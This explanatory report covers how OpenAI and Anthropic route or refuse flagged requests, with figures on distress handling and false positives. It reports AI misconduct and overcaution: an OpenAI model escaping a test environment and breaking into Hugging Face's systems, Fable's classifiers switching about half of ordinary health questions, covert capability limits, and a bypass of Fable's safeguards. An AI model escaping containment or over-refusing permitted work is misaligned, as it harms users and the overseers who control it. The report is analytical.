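On October 3, 2025, OpenAI began sending sensitive messages to GPT-5 Instant, the fast version of GPT-5 and ChatGPT's default model, if the user had selected a non-reasoning model or left the choice to ChatGPT. It had updated Instant to recognise distress better, calm conversations down and direct people to crisis services. According to the release notes, Instant now did as well as GPT-5 Thinking on these messages. OpenAI's reason for the change was that Instant could give a helpful answer sooner.

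This removed the original reason for choosing a reasoning model. In September, OpenAI had argued that a model that thinks for longer applies the rules more reliably. A month later, a fast model trained specifically to handle distress could apparently match a reasoning model. Reasoning may have been a useful substitute before that training, but it was no longer what made the receiving model safer.

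The switch was still meant to move people in distress away from models without the new training. It therefore mattered most to people who had chosen GPT-4o. Someone already using Instant had the improved model for every message and gained little from the switch. OpenAI could also have retrained GPT-4o, but that would have changed the model its users wanted to keep.

OpenAI's evidence for the change is thinner than its statement suggests. The release note gives no side-by-side scores for Instant and Thinking. The results OpenAI published later that month compare the new Instant with its earlier version and GPT-4o, so they don't show whether it matched the reasoning model it replaced.

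### What fell by 65 to 80%

Those results appeared on October 27 in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) and in a companion post. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners had contributed to the work, for example by writing ideal responses or rating the models' answers. OpenAI's main claim was that responses that fell short of its desired behaviour had dropped by 65% to 80%. The company used three kinds of measurement.

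| Area | Estimated fall in unwanted responses in real traffic | Fall in unwanted responses compared with GPT-4o, rated by clinicians | Automated test score, August version to October version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 65% | 39% (677 responses) | 27% to 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 52% (630 responses) | 77% to 91% |
| Emotional reliance | About 80% | 42% (507 responses) | 50% to 97% |

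The automated scores show the largest gains and need the most caution. An AI grader produced them by scoring more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each area. OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the August version was bound to score poorly. The company says the error rates do not represent typical traffic. The older self-harm tests in the addendum show smaller gains. The score for conversations about the intention to self-harm rose from 87.4% to 93.3%, and the score for requests for instructions rose from 80.5% to 89.0%.

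The clinicians' ratings are harder to dismiss because the raters had relevant training. They still found a clear improvement, though a smaller one. But they often disagreed about what counted as a good answer, with agreement between raters ranging from 71% to 77%. This makes it hard to say how well any model performs here.

None of the addendum's scores measures the effect of switching models. OpenAI gave test conversations to two versions of the same model and compared the answers, so the October version's scores don't depend on whether the router sends it any messages. The figures from real traffic are closer to what users experienced, but for mental health and emotional reliance OpenAI attributes the improvement to the model update. For self-harm it credits "additional safeguards and the improved model" together. The companion post lists rerouting among its recent changes, so the switch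 may have contributed to that figure, but OpenAI doesn't say how much.

The comparison with GPT-4o gives the closest estimate of how much a switch helped. If someone using GPT-4o wrote about suicide and the router flagged the message, the updated GPT-5 would answer instead. In difficult conversations of this kind, clinicians found 52% fewer unwanted answers from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. But a switch helps only when the router flags the message. If it flagged eight in ten such messages, and the ones it missed were no harder than the rest, unwanted answers would fall by about 42% overall. Neither document gives the router's actual rate, so eight in ten is only an illustration. The real benefit would probably be smaller, because a router is more likely to miss subtle messages, which are also the ones where GPT-4o most needed replacing.

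### Distress inside an ordinary task

A person may ask for help with a letter, a story or a list of things to sort out, and mention only in passing why they need it. Transluce's evaluation, published in August 2026, tested how models respond in cases like these, and was much broader than OpenAI's own tests. Transluce created 157 simulated users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, many of them intended as difficult cases, and ran more than 50,000 conversations with 77 versions of models from several companies. Automated judges scored the conversations for 14 behaviours, which Transluce had defined with over 30 clinical experts. To make the simulated users more realistic, Transluce used anonymised information from OpenAI and Anthropic about how people talk to their chatbots.

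When the crisis was obvious, the newest models did much better than GPT-4o's generation. They almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they more often helped people reach human support. They still reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model. Many of the remaining failures came when a model treated the person's situation as a practical task. Recent models helped with creative writing about suicide even when the details suggested the user was writing about themselves. A few helped users prepare for death in other ways, such as by drafting farewell notes to family.

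Axios' *Study* (2026) adds that single replies increasingly contain both help and harm. A model may urge the user to seek support and then provide the farewell note anyway. Better detection alone would not fix such cases, because the model has already detected something wrong. Sarah Schwettmann, Transluce's chief scientist, told Axios that models are also poor at detecting distress in these requests. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reported on research that found chatbots good at spotting distress but often poor at directing people to help.

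A router faces the same difficulty before any model answers. A calm, businesslike request for a farewell letter may contain less emotional language than "That's amazing, Nexus". A router that relies heavily on tone could therefore switch the cheerful user and miss the one in danger. Lex's exchanges and Transluce's simulations can't establish that this happened, since they come from different years and Transluce scored the models' answers. But they show why detecting "emotional topics" is a poor substitute for recognising risk. Even a correct flag would help little if the receiving model also wrote the letter, and Axios reports that most of the models in the study were too willing to help with such tasks.

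Transluce also compared models in consumer apps with models in the API. Apart from banners listing crisis services, the apps were not generally safer. OpenAI built its distress routing into the ChatGPT app, so if any of it was still running during the tests, it made no general difference that Transluce could detect. The tests don't show how well the switch worked in 2025, because OpenAI had already removed GPT-4o from the ChatGPT app and Transluce could test it only through the API, without the safeguards it once had in the app.

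Crisis tests also leave out many of the conversations the September router could catch. In September 2026 OpenAI released a benchmark developed with more than 80 licensed mental health experts. *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presents it as a response to the field's focus on emergencies. The benchmark is meant to also cover conversations about everyday stress, difficult relationships and supporting someone else. For users in these conversations, the case for switching depends on whether the receiving model gives better ordinary advice, which takes more than avoiding dangerous answers.

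### What ChatGPT does now

OpenAI has ended much of the original arrangement. On December 11, 2025, it stopped automatically moving users on its Free and Go plans to a reasoning model for harder questions, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* reported. Storyboard18 (2025) wrote that this also ended the safeguard for sensitive conversations, and that OpenAI considered GPT-5.2 Instant good enough to handle them. The loss was probably smaller than that report implies, because those users' sensitive messages had already been going to a fast model since October.

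On February 13, 2026, OpenAI removed from ChatGPT both GPT-4o, the model that had caused most concern, and the models that had taken over from it, GPT-5 Instant and GPT-5 Thinking. By May, OpenAI was describing a different approach, training the default model to recognise risk and giving it safety summaries from earlier conversations. Unlike a switch to another model, a summary gives the model information that the message doesn't contain. A summary may therefore be more useful for the farewell letter in a calm tone, if the person said something revealing in an earlier chat.

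OpenAI's internal tests of that approach are encouraging. In long single conversations, its updates improved the rate of safe responses by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases. Across separate conversations, the rate for GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model, improved by 39%. These are relative gains on deliberately difficult cases, and OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so readers can't tell how often the model still fails. The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so an error in one could still affect a later chat. OpenAI acknowledges that warning signs can still be hidden in otherwise ordinary conversations.

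Outside testers have had less encouraging results with another of ChatGPT's protections, its alerts to parents. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated in October 2026, testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen accounts linked to a parent's, and no alert reached the parents. ChatGPT may still have noticed the signs. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) says that trained reviewers also help decide when to notify parents, so the failure could have come at a later stage.

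Since October 2026, GPT-6 Sol has answered ordinary chats for most paying users and GPT-6 Luna has answered them on the Free and Go plans, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*. The entries covering that change, from late September through October, don't mention the routing of sensitive conversations, and it is unclear whether any of that routing remains. In 2025 OpenAI argued that how carefully ChatGPT answered someone in a crisis shouldn't depend on which model they had selected. If the routing is gone, people on the Free and Go plans get equally careful answers only if Luna handles these conversations as well as Sol does.

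## The case for refusing openly or letting the user choose

When a check flags a message, a company can decline it openly or ask the user what to do next, instead of sending it to another model. People prefer these alternatives for different reasons. ChatGPT users attached to GPT-4o wanted replies from the model they had picked. Developers need their software to behave as it did when they tested it, and some AI researchers would rather get an open refusal than a weaker answer.

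### Adults who had picked GPT-4o

OpenAI had given GPT-4o's users reason to think it would respect their choice of model. When it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without notice, then brought it back for paying customers within days because so many people protested. Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Brings Back Legacy ChatGPT 4o Model in Response to Outcry* (2025) quotes Altman admitting that suddenly withdrawing models people used in their work was a mistake. Willison recorded that on August 12 Altman promised plenty of notice before any future removal. About six weeks later, users who had selected GPT-4o found that other models were writing some of the replies.

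A petition from September 27, *Bring Back Full Creative Freedom in ChatGPT*, collected 3,850 signatures. It asked for an opt-out or "Adult Mode" and clear notice of each switch, and said signatories did not want OpenAI to remove its safeguards. A smaller petition, *Keep GPT‑4o as a Separate Legacy Model*, came from subscribers who said they paid for ChatGPT Plus specifically to use GPT-4o. On this view, someone who pays for one model and gets another's reply hasn't received what they bought, however good the reply is. Lex argued that silent switching could count as deceptive trading under Australian consumer law, though the argument would be much weaker if users could see the switch.

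The complaints continued when OpenAI took questions about GPT-5.1 on Reddit. The Decoder reported that users described being switched to another model after venting about work or writing violent scenes for a Dungeons & Dragons game. Some neurodivergent users said they relied on ChatGPT to organise their thoughts, and that the interruptions made it harder to use. Others asked why ChatGPT had a model picker at all if OpenAI could override it. The Decoder warned against treating these users as typical, since most ChatGPT users never explore the choice of model.

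In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) examined 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag #keep4o from the first nine days of the August protest. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion or something like it, and 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks. About 28% of posts about losing a choice also used the language of rights, compared with 15% of other posts, but they were not significantly more likely to use the language of grief and friendship. This suggests that the demand for choice was not just an expression of attachment. But Lai's measure of rights language includes talk of choice and consent, so the two categories partly overlap by definition. The posts also came from only 381 accounts and predate the safety router.

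*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) also covers the period when the router was in use, drawing on 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026. Of the posts that made a specific demand, 42% called for OpenAI to keep or restore GPT-4o, about 21% opposed changes to how the model behaved (a category that includes routing and safety mechanisms), and 20% called for more control over the choice of model. Half of the posts calling for control appealed to users' rights, compared with only 15% of those opposing the changes. People who opposed the changes more often wrote that the alternatives were no match for GPT-4o or that they preferred its style. Much of the anger about routing might therefore have faded if people had liked the model they were switched to better.

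Wu's figures are rough. The AI model GPT-4o mini sorted the posts into categories, and Wu has so far checked only the coding of people's reasons against other coders, on a sample of 200 posts. People who post under a campaign's hashtag are also likely to agree with it.

Some users also resented what the switch implied about them. Lex pointed out that if OpenAI justifies the router as a response to acute distress, it treats everyone whose messages are rerouted as a possible crisis case. In a press release, the #keep4o community accused OpenAI of teaching people to trust the model and then calling that trust a psychiatric problem.

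### A preference for the model that agrees

The main reply to these users is that people may prefer a model that is harming them. A model that affirms whatever people tell it is pleasant to talk to. Someone who is becoming delusional may value it most, and may also be least able to choose a safer answer when they need one. The Decoder quotes Altman saying that some users loved GPT-4o and that it caused others harm they did not want. The OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms* (2026) reports that by the time OpenAI retired the model in February 2026, it faced eight lawsuits alleging that GPT-4o's affirming replies had contributed to suicides and mental health crises.

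Users could instead decide in advance, while they are well, whether to allow switching. That would suit a novelist who is tired of interruptions, but the people most attached to GPT-4o would probably be among the first to opt out. It would also require OpenAI to distinguish adults from minors such as Adam Raine, the 16-year-old whose parents sued the company.

A narrower opt-out would address more of the complaints. OpenAI could let adults turn off switching for emotional topics in general but keep it for signs of immediate danger. This would work only if the router could tell heartbreak from danger. Such an opt-out would fit Altman's reply to critics in October 2025, in which he defended greater freedom for adults but said that guardrails around mental health would stay (Fortune, 2025).

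Moving people away from a familiar model can also upset them. In *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), clinical psychologist Stephanie Johnson said that some users might grieve for GPT-4o as they would for a friend. She was talking about its permanent removal. A switch for one message is a much smaller loss, but a sudden change of tone just after someone has confided something painful could feel like a rejection. Users often called the newer models cold. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical assessment of several generations of GPT models, disputes that they had become less empathetic. If it is right, users may have been reacting to something else, such as greater caution.

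### Software built for one model

Developers object for more practical reasons. They write prompts for a particular model, test the results and sell a product that depends on them. OpenAI's API supports this by offering dated snapshots, which are fixed versions of a model. If a different model answers some requests, those tests no longer cover everything the customer sees.

A substitute can also be technically incompatible. Anthropic's developer documentation describes a reasoning setting that Claude Sonnet 5.5 accepts but Sonnet 5, the model it falls back to, does not, so the API has to turn reasoning off for the second attempt. Developers can also mark a large image to be rejected instead of shrunk, and Anthropic's automatic fallback skips models that would need to shrink it. The API can detect problems like these, but it can't check whether the second model will follow a prompt as closely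 as the first or format its answer as the rest of the software expects.

Some developers accept switching under certain conditions. Addy Osmani gave the example of someone who asked Fable for its favourite lobe-finned fish and got an answer from Opus, apparently because the classifier flagged the question as biology. Osmani expected Anthropic to correct such mistakes and firmly asked only for transparency.

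A refusal can be just as disruptive. In *The safety penalty* (2026), David Bianco of Cisco Talos, a security research group, argues that refusals take time defenders can't spare during an attack. His main example is from July 2026, when an OpenAI model escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's usual cloud model refused to help investigate. Having to turn to GLM-5.2, a model the company could run itself, delayed its response.

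Bianco advises security teams to have a substitute ready or use a model that won't refuse. This advice supports a fallback that the customer has chosen. Another model from the same company might also have refused the forensic work, and Bianco's main concern is who ultimately decides what a customer's AI may do.

### A block instead of a weaker answer

The researchers' argument grew out of a dispute over Fable 5's launch, when Anthropic secretly weakened the model's help with building frontier language models. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that critics expected a tool either to do what they asked or to tell them it wouldn't. Nathan Lambert, who works on open AI models, lost more trust over the silent weakening than he would have over restricted access. After Anthropic made the limit visible, Lambert wrote in *Anthropic walks back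 silently nerfing AI researchers* that he could test Fable in his own work and know whether he was restricted. He still disliked the restriction but could plan around it.

A visible limit also lets people report mistakes. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026) argues that complaints had helped Anthropic make earlier classifiers more precise, and that people can't complain about a flag they don't know about.

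These arguments favour openness, which a labelled switch also provides. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* describes Fable's visible fallback for cybersecurity and biology as a good mechanism that Anthropic could have used from the start. The further argument for a refusal is that the user should decide what happens next, and a switch removes that choice. After a refusal, someone can rewrite the question, try another company's model, ask a colleague, apply for trusted access or decide that Opus is good enough.

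A weaker answer can also look complete. Suppose an analyst asks whether a piece of malware can spread to other machines, and Opus gives a fluent reply that misses how the malware spreads. The analyst may stop looking, whereas a refusal would have sent them to another tool. The label shows which model answered, but not what Fable would have added.

On the other side, a weaker model's answer is often all the person needs. One commenter on *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* was checking doubtful mathematics in a machine learning paper when the conversation switched to Opus 4.8. The commenter found the work very good but would not have noticed the change without the notice. This one person's experience supports both switching models and telling the user.

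The argument for blocking a flagged message applies mainly to technical work, because a developer who gets a refusal can look for help elsewhere, while someone in a crisis may not.

### Switching by default

Claude users who want a block can get one in many cases by turning off the switching setting. For them, the remaining disagreement is about the default. The table compares Anthropic's current defaults with the ones OpenAI used when it introduced switching.

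| Product | After a flag, by default | Control for the user or developer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude apps | A less capable model usually answers, with a notice | Can turn switching off, so the conversation pauses |
| Claude API | The request ends in a refusal that usually gives a category | Can turn fallback on and choose the receiving models |
| ChatGPT, emotional topics, September 2025 | Another model answers and identifies itself if asked | No opt-out |
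| GPT-5.3-Codex, cybersecurity, February 2026 | GPT-5.2 answers | Can regain access through an identity check |
| GPT-5.3-Codex in OpenAI's API | The request returns an error | Can apply for trusted access |

Anthropic doesn't explain in its documentation why the default differs between its apps and its API, but the two situations suggest a reason. Anthropic controls the screen in its apps, so it can show a notice and label the answer. The user is waiting for a reply and may not know which other model to try. If Claude is working through a long task by itself, a pause could leave it idle until the user comes back.

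Through the API, Anthropic receives requests from another company's software. It can't make that software tell its users about a switch, and it doesn't know which models the developer has tested. A switch also changes the price, because Anthropic bills the receiving model's answer at that model's rates. A refusal gives the developer a signal that their code can act on.

Leaving the choice to developers creates its own risk. Anthropic's API reports a refusal as a successful response, not an error, and the response may contain no text. If the developer hasn't planned for this, the software may show its user a blank reply. Anthropic advises developers to count refusals separately and to set up fallback everywhere their software calls the model. Developers can let Anthropic pick the receiving model, which may change when Anthropic updates its recommendations. They can also list up to three models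 themselves, which lets them restrict fallback to models they have tested.

Defaults matter because many people never change them. For most app users, visibly switching models is probably more useful than pausing, as long as those who dislike it can turn it off. ChatGPT's router in 2025 was harder to defend because users had no way to disable it, as Nield reported in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*.

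### What the disagreement depends on

Much of the dispute is about how often the flags are right. If OpenAI's router had acted only when someone was in danger, few of the people who signed the petitions would have been switched. Supporters of switching think a mistaken switch does the user little harm, but a developer who has built a product around one model would disagree.

The two sides also disagree about how much it helps to tell the user. A notice and an off switch would meet most of Lambert's practical concerns and Osmani's one firm request. They would do less for people who object to the restriction itself, such as the developer Salvatore Sanfilippo. In a post that Reece (2026) republished, he called it "deeply wrong" to block harmless questions about language model research.

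The last disagreement is about how a switch affects the conversation and the people who review it. A refusal leaves a conversation in which one model wrote all the assistant's responses, whereas after a switch a second model builds on the first one's work, and reviewers have to establish which model was responsible for what. Independent testers of Fable 5 faced this problem straight away. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, they could either let Opus 4.8 answer the flagged tasks or count those tasks as failures.

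## How often the flags are wrong

Anthropic has said how often Fable 5 switched models at launch, but that figure counts justified and mistaken flags together, so it isn't an error rate. The most detailed outside measurement covers one subject over four days in June 2026. Still, simple arithmetic suggests that most people whose messages are flagged mean no harm.

### Why most flags fall on harmless people

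In an invented example, an assistant handles 1,000,000 sessions, of which 100 are malicious. A check catches 95% of the malicious sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The check therefore flags 95 malicious sessions and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so fewer than one in a hundred of the flagged sessions is malicious.

This happens because misuse is rare. If 100,000 of the million sessions were malicious, the same check would produce 95,000 correct flags and 9,000 false ones, so about 91% of its flags would be right. In general, the share of flags that are right is *pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*), where *p* is the share of sessions that are malicious, *c* is the share of malicious sessions that the check catches, and *f* is the share of harmless sessions it wrongly flags. When *p* is tiny, *f* matters far more than *c*. In the first example, catching every malicious session would add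 only five correct flags. For half the flags to be right, the check could wrongly flag only about one harmless session in 10,500.

A second check on the flagged sessions helps much more. If it were as accurate as the first, it would still flag about 90 malicious sessions and 100 harmless ones, so nearly half the remaining flags would be right. This is a good reason for Anthropic to follow its cybersecurity probe with a classifier. But the estimate assumes that the two stages make unrelated mistakes, and the same alarming phrase could cause a false flag at both.

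About 105 false flags for every correct one may be acceptable if a mistaken switch does the user little harm. Anthropic accepts many of its false positives on purpose. It sets its classifiers to flag some requests that it knows are probably harmless, which it calls the "safety margin". A request has to look very clearly safe to avoid a flag. For Fable 5, Anthropic made the margin larger than in any earlier launch.

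Companies and users may also disagree about which flags are wrong. In the system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic describes false positives as uses that "the classifier is not intended to block". A vaccine researcher who asks how to grow a virus means no harm, but Anthropic intends to switch such requests because they are dual-use, so by its definition the flag is correct. A classifier could therefore have very few false positives by Anthropic's count even if most of the people it switches are honest.

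### Five hundred health questions

Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer Health Questions*, put 500 questions to Fable 5 between June 9 and 12, 2026. The questions came from HealthSearchQA, a public collection of 3,173 health questions like those people type into search engines. The researchers entered each question once, in a new chat in Claude's web app with default settings. Two reviewers independently recorded whether a notice of a switch appeared before any answer. They agreed on 474 of the 500 questions, and a third reviewer decided the rest.

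Fable 5 switched to another model on 243 of the 500 questions (48.6%) before writing anything. It answered 236 in full, and a safety interruption cut off its answers to the other 21 partway through. The safeguards therefore stepped in on 52.8% of the questions. The researchers found the interrupted answers more worrying than the switches, because a patient might read an alarming statement without the qualification that would have followed it.

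| Group of questions | Switched before any answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Oncology | 32 of 36 | 88.9% |
| Reproductive health and obstetrics | 23 of 29 | 79.3% |
| Infectious disease | 34 of 50 | 68.0% |
| Mental and behavioural health | 5 of 19 | 26.3% |
| Prognosis or severity, any subject | 101 of 160 | 63.1% |
| Definition, any subject | 137 of 276 | 49.6% |
| Diagnosis, any subject | 1 of 34 | 2.9% |
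| Treatment, any subject | 0 of 21 | 0% |

Fable nearly always switched on questions containing certain words. It switched on all 10 questions with "spread", 21 of 22 with "survive", 27 of 30 with "cancer" and 47 of 54 with "cured". It rarely or never switched on questions with "pain", "stop" or "how do I know". It answered when asked how to tell whether a breast lump is cancerous, but switched when asked how common breast cancer is in men. It also answered whether high blood pressure can cause blue lips, but switched on the same question about low blood pressure. Neither of the switched questions seems likely to help anyone make a weapon.

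These results suggest that the classifier reacted more to the vocabulary of disease than to danger, but they don't prove it. The paired questions differ in meaning as well as wording, a problem that also limited Lex's comparison of two ChatGPT messages. Treatment questions tend to contain fewer biological terms, so the study can't separate the effect of question type from that of vocabulary. With only 21 treatment questions, the true rate for that group could be as high as about 15%.

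The researchers had to enter every question by hand while Fable was available, so they used the first 500 from an alphabetical list. Alphabetical order groups questions by their opening words, which often determine the type of question. Questions about prognosis or severity made up 32% of the sample but only 13.4% of the full collection. Diagnosis questions, which Fable rarely switched, were also overrepresented. When the researchers reweighted the results to match the full collection, the overall rate was 48.8% by question type and 47.5% by medical subject, so the ordering probably didn't distort it much.

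The researchers also gave the 500 questions to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, which declined 95 of them (19%). It answered 218 of the 243 questions on which Fable had switched, and declined 70 of the 257 on which Fable had not. The two systems reacted to largely different questions, which is further reason to doubt that Fable was picking out the dangerous ones. The overall rates are harder to compare because the user gets no answer when Gemini declines, whereas Opus 4.8 may well have answered after a switch. The researchers did not record whether it did, so their results show how often people lost access to Fable but not how good the advice they got was.

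The 48.6% rate partly reflects a deliberately broad rule, not just classifier errors. Anthropic had said at launch that Fable would fall back on most biology and chemistry requests, and much of medicine is biology. The study shows how many everyday questions that rule covered. Most of the 243 switches were probably false positives in the ordinary sense, but nobody independently checked that each question was harmless, and 73 of the 500 touched on sensitive matters such as emergencies or mental health. Anthropic has since replaced the classifier that the study tested.

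### Under 5% of sessions, and half of health questions

Anthropic's launch figure, under 5% of sessions, covers every subject, including programming and office work, so it doesn't conflict with the study's result. If 4% of all sessions were about health and Fable switched in half of them, health would add only two percentage points to the overall rate, but someone who asked only about health would see a switch in half of their sessions.

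The two figures also measure different things, though this probably explains less of the gap between them than the difference in subject does. Anthropic counts a session once, however many of its requests are flagged. Longer sessions give the classifiers more chances to flag something, so a rate per session will usually be higher than a rate per request. In the health study, each question had its own chat, so the 48.6% is also a rate per session, but for very short sessions.

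Outside testers got very different rates at launch, depending on what they asked. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* collects several of these rates, and the table lists them alongside the other two figures.

| What Fable 5 was asked | Counted by | Share switched or refused |
|---|---|---|
| Everything early users brought to it | Session | Under 5% |
| Artificial Analysis' index of ten tests | Task | About 8% |
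| Agents' Last Exam, a set of long tasks | Task | About 35% |
| Consumer health questions | Question | 48.6% |
| Vals AI's biology and cybersecurity questions | Question | Nearly 100% |

Vals AI tested Fable on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Fable scored 93.18% when Opus 4.8 could answer the questions that Fable refused, and 55.56% when Vals AI counted those refusals as failures. The difference comes from refused questions that Opus got right, so the classifiers must have flagged at least roughly 38% of an ordinary science exam.

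If Fable switched models in under 5% of sessions, it switched wrongly in under 5% of them. But nearly all of those switches could still have been mistaken. In the hypothetical million sessions, a check that flagged 5% would flag 50,000, and at most 100 of those could be malicious.

### The suspension and the changes after it

Anthropic took Fable 5 offline on June 12, three days after its release, because of a US government order, not because of false positives. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order came that afternoon and required the company to withhold Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from all foreign nationals, including its own employees. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

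The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic reviewed the report and found that less capable models, including Opus 4.8, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. It argued that such a narrow bypass did not justify recalling the model. In its June 12 statement, it also acknowledged that many users thought the safeguards were too broad. The users and the government could both have been right, because a check can flag thousands of harmless requests and still miss one it was meant to stop.

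The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day with a new cybersecurity classifier that closed a bypass Anthropic considered minor. The restricted subjects stayed the same, but the cyber checks caught more. Anthropic warned that the new classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but didn't estimate how much more often.

| Date in 2026 | Change to Fable's checks | Effect on false positives |
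|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Launch, with most biology and chemistry requests switched | Many, by design |
| June 11 | Anthropic announces that the hidden limit on frontier AI development will become visible | More for a time |
| July 1 | New cybersecurity classifier | More in coding and debugging |
| August 6 | Narrower biology rules | Substantially fewer in biology |
| September 1 | Fable 5.1, which may look for vulnerabilities in source code | Fewer than Fable 5 at launch, more than Opus 5 |

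The June 11 entry comes from Anthropic's notice about the hidden limit, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. In the same post, thezvi calls the range of biology questions that triggered a switch at launch "sometimes comically" broad.

In Anthropic's tests, the August update cut biology fallbacks by about 85% across its products, and the company expected far fewer on everyday matters such as lab results, symptoms and schoolwork. If the 85% cut applied evenly to the health study, the rate would fall from 48.6% to about 7%. The real rate might be lower, because Anthropic rewrote the rules to exempt this kind of question and kept the switch for professional work such as virology, but finding out would require repeating the 500 questions. The update also reached Anthropic's own apps and API before the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so for a while,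 whether a question triggered the switch could depend on where someone asked it.

When Fable 5.1 came out in September, Anthropic again reported 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions, along with roughly 60% fewer per session in cybersecurity for some users, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). The biology figure probably repeats the August improvement rather than describing a second cut, since Anthropic says Fable 5.1 has the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. The cybersecurity figure can't be generalized to all users.

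### Security work, AI research and a fault at OpenAI

Anthropic's own tests found false positives in cybersecurity, even by its narrow definition. For the Fable 5.1 system card, Anthropic sampled cyber-related traffic from two older models, Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and used a language model to pick out purely defensive sessions, such as secure coding, fixing known vulnerabilities and responding to a break-in. Anthropic wants Fable to help with all of this work. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly less of it than Fable 5, but more than Opus 5 or Sonnet 5.

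This is better evidence than a collection of complaints, because Anthropic sampled real traffic. But a language model decided what counted as defensive, so some apparent false positives may be the model's mistakes. The people who used Opus 4.7 and 4.8 may also use Fable for different work. In a related test on finding vulnerabilities, Anthropic sampled traffic that its monitoring probes had picked out, which may contain more suspicious-looking work than usual.

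Mistaken flags can drive customers away. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions.

The evidence of wrong flags in AI research comes mostly from individual reports. One commenter's conversation, for example, switched to Opus during a check of the mathematics in a machine learning paper. Anthropic acknowledges in its developer documentation that harmless machine learning work can trigger the limit on frontier AI development.

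AI safety researchers may have more trouble with the check for attempts to extract Claude's reasoning. Anthropic says prompts usually trigger it by asking the model to put its thinking into the answer, for example in a scratchpad or a field named "reasoning". The request can also appear in a tool description or in the system prompt, a developer's standing instructions to the model. Safety researchers often ask for written reasoning to study how a model reached a decision. A false flag here is worse for them than one in biology, because no other model takes over. The API provides a summary of the model's thinking, but that is a poor substitute if the study depends on the exact text.

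Some false flags are unrelated to the content of a request. In February 2026, the month OpenAI introduced rerouting for GPT-5.3-Codex, a fault in its system wrongly flagged users of Codex, its programming tool. Such an error could affect all of a person's work, because OpenAI could reroute whole accounts at the time. Testing a classifier on sample conversations would not reveal this kind of fault, which arises in the system that applies the flags to real users.

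### Which mistakes Anthropic charges for

Anthropic's billing rules are indirect evidence of where it thinks its checks are most accurate. When a classifier stops a request before the model has written anything, Anthropic charges for the request if the category is biology, frontier AI development or extraction of reasoning. It doesn't charge if the category is cybersecurity or other harms, or if the refusal has no named category. If the flag comes partway through an answer, Anthropic charges for the input and the text already written, whatever the category.

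The charge is meant to deter attacks on the safeguards. Anthropic says on its help page that the three charged categories had its lowest false positive rates as of September 2026. This implies that it considers its cyber flags less reliable, which fits its warning that even routine security work will often trigger a switch. It also means Anthropic measures false positives by category, though it doesn't give the rates alongside the rule.

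Biology's place on the list is surprising, because in June Anthropic was knowingly switching almost every biology question. The August update probably explains part of the change, and the definition of a false positive may explain more. If Anthropic counts a switched question about drug design as a correct flag, biology can have a low false positive rate while professional biologists still can't use Fable for much of their work.

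The developer documentation describes the evidence slightly differently, as "low volumes of false positives". A low volume doesn't imply a low rate. Few people build the infrastructure for training frontier models, so the check on that work could produce few false flags in total even if most of its flags were wrong.

The charge for a short flagged question is trivial. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens (a token is a word or part of one), a flagged request that includes 100,000 tokens of earlier conversation would cost about a dollar, before any discount for text the API has stored. Software that triggers the same false flag many times a day could run up a noticeable bill.

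### What data would settle the error rate

Experts could remove most of the uncertainty about false positives by judging a random sample of flagged requests in each category against a published definition. They would need to report separately on clear mistakes, requests in the safety margin and dual-use requests that Anthropic meant to switch. Readers could then decide whether to count the vaccine researcher's case as a false positive. They would also need the total number of harmless requests in each subject, because the share of flags that are wrong isn't enough to work out how often a doctor or a security analyst should expect a wrong flag.

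The traffic Anthropic keeps for 30 days, partly to find and reduce false positives, already contains much of the material needed to estimate how often flags are wrong. Anthropic also invites users to report mistaken flags. Those reports can show that some flags are wrong, but not how often, because many people will accept the answer from Opus without reporting the mistake.

Missed attacks are much harder to measure. In the invented example, the check misses five malicious sessions among the 989,906 it didn't flag. A reviewer who read 10,000 of those at random would almost certainly find none. Companies therefore have to estimate misses by attacking their own systems or running test sets of harmful requests. Fable 5.1's classifiers got the highest possible score on one such set, but so would a classifier that flagged everything. A useful report would give the rates of both missed attacks and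 false alarms for the same version of the classifier.

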